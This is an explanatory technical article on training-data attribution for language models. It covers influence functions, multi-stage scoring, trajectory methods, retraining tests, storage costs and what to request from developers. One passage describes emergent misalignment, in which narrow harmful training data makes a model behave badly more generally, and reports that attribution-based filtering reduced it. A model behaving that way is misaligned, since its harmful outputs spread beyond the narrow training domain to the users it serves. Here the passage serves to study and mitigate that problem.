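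They then removed those sentences and retrained with the same starting weights and data order. Accuracy on test sentences not used in the scoring fell further than when they removed random sentences of matching length and word frequency. This happened for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The median drop was 11.4 points for the phenomenon the removed sentences were selected for and only 0.3 for another phenomenon.

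The conclusion that these groups of sentences help the model learn particular rules doesn't depend on influence functions being accurate, because retraining tested it directly. EK-FAC was needed only to find good candidates. The finding that the selected sentences share grammatical structure with the phenomenon also holds as a description of what EK-FAC selected. Those sentences met the phenomenon's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

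The experiment can't identify helpful sentences that EK-FAC missed, including any that mattered early but had small gradients by the chosen checkpoint. A trajectory method might have found 60,000 sentences whose removal did more damage. The researchers also didn't test the ranking within the group or the effect of any one sentence. Dai and colleagues interpret a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of what retraining would produce.

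The setting also favored a final-weights method because the models trained for 40 epochs, so each sentence could influence them at many stages of training. A large model that sees most documents once is a harder case, and nobody has run a comparable removal test on one.

### Models trained in stages

Most models that people use are trained further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions. Their final weights may then be far from any minimum of the pretraining loss, and an influence function has no good justification for treating them as one. In the earlier two-stage parcel example, the influence function predicted that w would rise by 1, but the true effect was zero. The 2023 study of models with up to 52 billion parameters applied influence functions to the pretrained model instead, which doesn't show how much of a document's effect remained after fine-tuning.

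Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, developed a score that links the two stages. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, adapted it to language models in which fine-tuning changes all the weights. They assume that the fine-tuned weights minimize

fine-tuning loss + (α/2) × ‖θ − pretrained weights‖²

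The second term represents the pull of the starting point. At the minimum, the slopes of the two terms cancel. If the pretrained weights shift by a small amount d, the fine-tuned weights must therefore shift by

α × (H_fine + αI)⁻¹ × d

H_fine is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. An ordinary influence function on the pretrained model supplies d. Leaving out constants, the full score is

query gradient × (H_fine + αI)⁻¹ × H_pre⁻¹ × document gradient

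Bao and colleagues compute the query gradient and H_fine at the fine-tuned weights, and the document gradient and H_pre at the pretrained weights. They use EK-FAC to approximate the inverses of H_fine and H_pre.

Suppose w settles at 5 on the original four parcels, and the second stage trains on 10-day parcels with α = 1. Fine-tuning then moves w to 7.5, halfway between 5 and 10. Removing the 2-day parcel from the first stage raises the first-stage weight from 5 to 6 and the final weight from 7.5 to 8, so the final weight changes half as much. As α approaches zero, the final weight approaches 10 and the effect of removing the parcel disappears.

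The share of a change that survives in a direction with curvature σ is α/(σ + α). With α = 1/(ηK), where η is the learning rate and K is the number of fine-tuning steps, this resembles SOURCE's exp(−ηKσ). For example, when ηK = 100, both formulas give a surviving share of about 99% where the curvature is 0.0001 and almost none where it is 1. If a developer publishes the fine-tuning learning rates and step count, outsiders can therefore calculate a reasonable starting value for α, which Bao and colleagues leave to the user.

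The method requires the data from both stages and the weights at the end of each. That is more than a strict final-weights method uses but far less than a full training record, and many developers already release a pretrained model alongside the fine-tuned one. The method still assumes pretraining reached a minimum and fine-tuning kept the weights close to their pretrained values. The second assumption is more plausible for a short round of instruction tuning than for a long second stage on new text. Each additional stage would need its own Hessian and saved weights. Reinforcement learning is harder to include because changing the pretrained weights would also change the training data the model generates.

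Bao and colleagues found that their two-stage score traced facts better than an ordinary influence function, and they used it to explain answers from dolly-v2-3b, an instruction-tuned model. However, they considered only pretraining texts similar in meaning to the query, which would exclude passages like the one about Gerlaw City. Fact tracing is also an indirect test, since TrackStar's results show that the passages stating a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model. A more direct test, following Dai and colleagues, would be to remove the top-scoring pretraining text from a small model's corpus, repeat both stages, and compare the damage with that from removing the text an ordinary influence function scores highest.

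## Choosing what to test and what to ask developers to release

No published experiment shows whether final weights are enough to attribute the full pretraining of a large language model. But for one model and one question, an investigator can compare EK-FAC with a trajectory method over a stretch of training short enough to check both by retraining.

### A test for one model

Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model often writes insecure code, and its developer wants to know whether EK-FAC can find the documents responsible. The developer could test it like this:

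1. Write down the question, the counterfactual and how much agreement would be good enough. Choosing data for the next model calls for average retraining, while explaining this model calls for a replay.
2. Compute EK-FAC scores at the final weights, then repeat the calculation with a new random sample of the corpus.
3. Compute the scores again at an earlier checkpoint, or after a short continuation of training if no earlier checkpoint exists.
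4. Choose a window of perhaps 100 steps that starts from a saved checkpoint. Score the documents in it with MAGIC or AdamW-influence, and score the same documents with EK-FAC at the weights where the window ends.
5. Remove random subsets of those documents, retrain the window each time, and measure the query loss.
6. Compare both methods' predictions with the measured losses, and compare the two sets of scores with each other.

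The repeat in step 2 provides a baseline for step 3. Suppose the two sets of scores at the final weights correlate at 0.8, and scores from the two checkpoints correlate at 0.72. If scores are equally repeatable at both checkpoints, the second correlation would be about 0.72/0.8 = 0.9 without sampling noise, so the movement of the weights changed the scores only a little.

Comparing influence scores at the final weights with scores at an earlier checkpoint is a better test than comparing them with scores after further training. Developers usually end training with a very low learning rate, and continuing at that rate hardly changes the weights, so the scores will match even if they varied during the run. A higher rate would change the weights more, but not in the way the original run did.

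The checkpoint that starts the window should include the optimizer state, and the window should keep the original batch size and learning rate. The successful 100-step windows in *MathaMAGICal* used larger batches than the original run, so the trajectory method may do worse at the original batch size. If so, the developer can try a shorter window, since 25-step windows on the smaller model in that paper scored 0.99.

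A replay holds the random choices fixed, so one retraining per subset is enough. Average retraining needs at least two per subset, with different shuffles, so that the developer can apply the noise correction from Vary and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, their correction for small numbers of subsets gave a typical error of about 3% with four subsets when the quantity measured was an average over many queries. For a single query, the standard error can still be up to about 0.15 with 48 subsets.

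Retraining a 100-step window 48 times takes 4,800 steps, and one MAGIC pass takes as much compute as another 300 to 500. The first stage of training for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 1.41 million steps, according to *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's attempt to repeat that run. Excluding EK-FAC, the test would take about 0.4% as much compute as the run.

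### What the results mean

| Result of the retraining test | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods predict well and give similar scores | The trajectory adds little for this question and window | Use EK-FAC |
| Both predict fairly well but give different scores | Each method captures part of the effect | Check whether both lists point to the same sources or topics |
| Only the trajectory method predicts well | The final weights lack information that this target needs, or EK-FAC has poor settings | Check the damping and the target before asking for more records |
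| Only EK-FAC predicts well | The derivative is unstable, or its formula does not match the optimizer | Shorten the window or use EK-FAC |
| Neither predicts well | Single documents have tiny effects, documents interact, or both methods are inaccurate | Remove larger groups and stop ranking single documents |

The case in the second row can easily occur. Two methods that each have a correlation of 0.7 with the outcomes could be uncorrelated with each other. If each method's correlation with the outcomes is 0.95, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.8.

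The result in the third row could have several causes. One is the damping, which should match the learning rates in the window rather than those of the whole run, because a document in a 100-step window can affect the model for at most 100 steps. Another is the choice of target, because EK-FAC may predict the average over several shuffles of the window much better than it predicts one replay. If so, final weights may be enough for planning the next model, and the developer needs the trajectory only to explain the current one.

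A third possibility is that EK-FAC would improve with averaging over more trained models. Vary and colleagues give a formula for forecasting this:

score with E models = score with K models × √((1 + c/K)/(1 + c/E))

Here c is the variance of the method's predictions between models, divided by the variance of its average prediction across subsets. If c is 1 and two models give a score of 0.40, ten models should give about 0.47. For most of the methods tested, forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured score. Such a forecast could save a developer from training eight more models for little gain, although this is practical mainly for fine-tuning.

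Comparing checkpoints in step 3 can't replace retraining. Stable scores could be wrong in the same way at both checkpoints. Changing scores show that the model's sensitivity changed, but the final scores might still predict the effect of removing training data, as they would for the toy network that eventually learned the cat perfectly with or without the dog.

### What a window leaves out

A window scores only the documents inside it. In the parcel example, a window covering the second batch would score the 6-day and 2-day parcels but not the 8-day parcel, which had a much larger effect on the final model than the 2-day parcel did.

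*MathaMAGICal* compares two small models, one pretrained on code and the other on web text, that were then given the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. MAGIC's attributions for windows within the arithmetic phase were almost perfect, with datamodeling scores of 0.995 and 0.996. But they could not credit the code, because the model had trained on it before the window began.

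A test on one window of training also measures effects at the end of that window. If the window is early in the run, later training may erase or amplify those effects. A window near the end of the run reduces this problem but covers only late data. Testing several windows shows whether EK-FAC's accuracy varies by stage, but good results in every window would not establish its accuracy for the whole run.

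### Which records answer which questions

| Materials | Questions they help answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and corpus | Which documents is the finished model most sensitive to? Which groups are worth removing in a retraining test? | What each document contributed during the run |
| These plus a few checkpoints | Did the model's sensitivity change? How much of one training stage survived the next? | What a document did in the batch that contained it |
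| These plus data order, learning rates and optimizer state | What would have happened without certain documents in a short window? | The effects of data outside the window |
| A replayable run | How would this model differ if training had skipped certain documents? | Which documents would matter in other runs |

Even the smallest request to developers should include the learning rates and step counts. They fit in a small text file, and an investigator can use them to choose the damping for EK-FAC.

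With a replayable run, anyone who has the resources to retrain can measure the exact effect of any group of documents they choose to test. A replayable run does not guarantee good scores for every document in the corpus, because MAGIC's derivative overflowed when researchers applied it to the full training of a small language model.

### What the records would take to store

A 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB, at two bytes per weight. A checkpoint for resuming training needs higher-precision weights and both of Adam's running averages. Storing all three numbers at 32 bits each takes 12 bytes per weight, or 84 GB.

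| What the developer saves for a 7-billion-parameter model | Storage |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint with 16-bit weights | 14 GB |
| One checkpoint with 32-bit weights and both Adam averages | 84 GB |
| Six of these full checkpoints | 504 GB |
| 16-bit weights at each of 500,000 steps | 7 PB |
| Full checkpoints at each of 500,000 steps | 42 PB |

For comparison, Olmo 3's published data format uses four bytes per token, according to *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, a page in the documentation for Google's MaxText training software. The 5.93 trillion tokens from the first stage of the 7-billion-parameter run therefore take up about 24 TB. Six full checkpoints would add about 2% to the size of a release that already included the corpus.

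A developer who can replay training exactly doesn't need to save every step. In a 16-step run, for example, the developer could save the state before steps 1, 5, 9 and 13. To work backward, the developer reruns steps 13 to 16 from the last saved state, keeping the intermediate states only until they have been used. The developer then does the same for steps 9 to 12, and so on back to step 1. This stores at most eight states at once and reruns training about once in total.

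With 500,000 steps, the same scheme would use about 707 segments of 707 steps each and require around 1,400 full states, or 119 TB instead of 42 PB. *Bergson* offers an option of this kind, with disk use that grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the REPLAY algorithm from Engstrom and colleagues splits each segment in two, it needs only about 38 states, or 3.2 TB, but must repeat training about 19 times.

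The data order takes almost no space to store if the software is deterministic. In Google's version of the Olmo pipeline, the random seed, the data shard and the step number determine which record comes next, so nobody has to store a list of the records in order.

Exact replay is realistic on the original system. When a machine failed during the second stage of Google's run, the resumed run repeated 127 steps with no difference in the logged loss. Replay on another system is harder. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes an attempt to recreate a published Pythia model from its original settings. How closely the models matched depended most on gradient accumulation, the number of small groups of examples whose gradients the software adds up before each update. The type of chip and the software versions also made some difference. Computers round after each addition, so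 grouping the same numbers differently can change the result slightly.

### Stand-ins for a missing model

An outsider who has the corpus but not the model can train a smaller model on the same data and attribute that instead. Zhang and colleagues tested this with TRAK, a final-weights method. They computed scores on a stand-in and checked them against retrained versions of the target:

| Target | Stand-in | Size relative to target | Datamodeling score |
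|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Another ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | Multilayer perceptron | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Another GPT-2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | Tiny GPT-2 with 3.7 million parameters | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Architecture mattered more than size. The ResNet-18 did worse than the TinyResNet, which has about 1/150 as many parameters, so models from the same family are not necessarily a good match. Zhang and colleagues also trained stand-ins to copy the target's outputs, but this hardly changed the scores, so API access to a hidden model may add little. The GPT-2 scores are low even when the architecture is identical, so they can be used to measure how much accuracy a stand-in loses but are not evidence that its scores are accurate.

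The evidence is more encouraging for questions about whole datasets. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different data mixtures. Across the mixtures, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model generally tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model closely, with 175 times less compute. This sometimes held even when the small model did no better than chance on a task. With 370 times less compute, the relationship weakened on two of six test sets, both made up of factual questions.

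Those results concern the choice of data mixture, not the influence of single documents. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself on image classifiers. On ImageNet, computing attributions with stand-ins up to 1,000 times smaller than the target lowered the datamodeling score only from 0.21 to 0.19. They also used small language models to select training data for the 760-million-parameter model, and the benefit began to fall when the small model used a quarter of the compute.

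Stand-ins are thus most useful for comparing sources or finding candidate groups. They are poorly suited to explaining a single run, because the block scores in *MathaMAGICal* barely correlated even between runs of the same model with different seeds.

With a small stand-in, an investigator can still test the effect of removing data from the entire training run, which a window does not allow. The smallest of the five Olmicro models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has 275 million parameters, and *Introducing Olmicro* puts its pretraining at about a day on a machine with eight B300 chips. A hundred retrainings would take one such machine over three months. However, 80% of the layers in these models are recurrent rather than full attention, so the models may be poor stand-ins for an ordinary transformer.

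An investigator can also use existing models to measure how much scores depend on chance. EleutherAI hosts versions of its 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differ only in data order. The investigator could compare EK-FAC scores across several of them without training anything.

### Attributing one's own fine-tuning

Someone studying a model with public weights but no checkpoints can fine-tune it and keep a complete record of the fine-tuning. *Bergson* recommends this for Llama and Qwen, where it is the only way to use MAGIC or SOURCE. This approach shows how the fine-tuning data changed the model, but not which pretraining documents gave it its earlier abilities.

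This is enough for some safety questions. *Bergson* describes earlier work on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly more generally. The model generates several answers to each prompt, and a second language model scores how strongly each answer shows the behavior. The query combines the gradients of the answers, weighting each by how far its score is above or below the average for that prompt. Filtering out the training data that attribution identified reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with a leading classifier for harmful text, and sometimes more.

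A developer can also release the records of a single training stage. According to Ai2, the interpretability company Goodfire used Ai2's open data and tools for preference training, which teaches a model to favor some answers over others. Goodfire traced unwanted behavior to individual examples and tested targeted fixes. If a behavior first appears after such a stage, asking for that stage's data and the weights from before and after it is a much smaller request than asking for the pretraining record.

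Even the fine-tuned weights may be unnecessary for selecting data. Zhang and colleagues scored fine-tuning passages using the original GPT-2 and got a datamodeling score of 0.18, compared with 0.16 using the fine-tuned model. Both scores are low, and with only 50 retrained models the difference means little. But training on the top 60% of passages worked about equally well with either model's scores, and better than training on a random 60%.

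### What current releases include

| Release | Pretraining corpus | Checkpoints | What outsiders can run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | Public, with tools to rebuild the data order | 154 per model | Pretraining, approximately |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | The tokens for each stage | All intermediate checkpoints | Pretraining, approximately |
| Olmicro (2026) | Public | 1,707 across five models | Pretraining, starting from saved training states |
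| Llama | Not released | Final only | Their own fine-tuning |
| Qwen | Not released | Final only | Their own fine-tuning |

Olmo 3 is still Ai2's main family of language models. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes training software for the next generation. Olmicro, which Ai2 released on November 30, 2026, is newer but much smaller. The release includes training states with the optimizer's averages, according to *Olmicro* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. An investigator should check any release for these averages, because checkpoints meant for running a model often contain only its weights.

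The Pythia replay shows why a stated corpus also needs checking. It tested whether a 2.8-billion-parameter model named as "deduplicated" had trained on the deduplicated version of the Pile. The experiments suggest that it most likely trained on the standard version. EK-FAC would run on either corpus without any sign of an error, but the wrong corpus would misrepresent how often the model had seen repeated documents.

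Even the most open releases don't make exact replay easy. Google's team started from Ai2's initial weights and matched the Olmo 3 results on held-out tests, but did not try to reproduce the trained weights exactly. They used one smooth learning-rate schedule where Ai2 had joined two, and they list using the public data mix as another simplification. Ai2's *All-in-one for researchers* offers public versions of the training scripts, but the originals run only on Ai2's internal system.

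A model's history may also include more than one run. Ettinger and colleagues trained two copies of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model in parallel during its second stage, then merged them. If the merge was an equal average, a small change in one copy's weights would change the merged weights by half as much. An investigator would need the records of both copies to trace the influence of a document from the first stage.

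For Llama and Qwen, the missing corpus also prevents final-weights attribution of pretraining. A publisher could still compute a gradient for one of its own articles, but it would have to estimate the curvature from a substitute corpus. The score would show how sensitive the model is to the article, but not whether the model trained on it, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a separate problem called membership inference. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model also has no public version from before post-training.

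### What to ask for

The reasons to request only the final weights and the training corpus are mostly practical. A developer can supply both after training, even if it hadn't planned to. The corpus is also the most useful item to request, since every method needs it. A full record of the training run would be less useful for now than it seems, because nobody has yet produced reliable trajectory scores for all of a language model's pretraining. EK-FAC, which uses the final weights, has already found groups of sentences whose removal measurably damaged small models.

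One argument for requesting records from the training run is that they can be lost, whereas attribution methods may improve long after training ends. Six full checkpoints take up little space compared with the corpus. The Pythia case also shows that outsiders sometimes need training records to confirm which corpus the developer used.

People who ask developers for the whole training run can also cite the history that final weights don't preserve and the large accuracy gap between MAGIC and EK-FAC in the GPT-2 replays. When Ai2 announced Olmo 3, it argued more broadly for opening every stage of development. It said that releasing only the finished model hides context people need to modify it, and that fuller access would increase trust.

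One objection to asking developers for a record of the training run is that few outsiders could use it. They would need enough computing power to repeat the training and a system close enough to the developer's to follow the same path. If their run matches the original only on test results, its document scores may not apply to the released model. Many requests also concern websites, topics or datasets. For these, influence scores from the final weights, followed by a removal test, may be enough.

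The case for saving the training run is stronger than the case for publishing all of it, because a developer that refuses to publish checkpoints can still keep them and run the window test for an auditor on its own machines. But the auditor has to ask before training starts. The request should cover the exact corpus, the learning rates, the data seed and code, and about six checkpoints with optimizer state, including one shortly before the end of each training stage.
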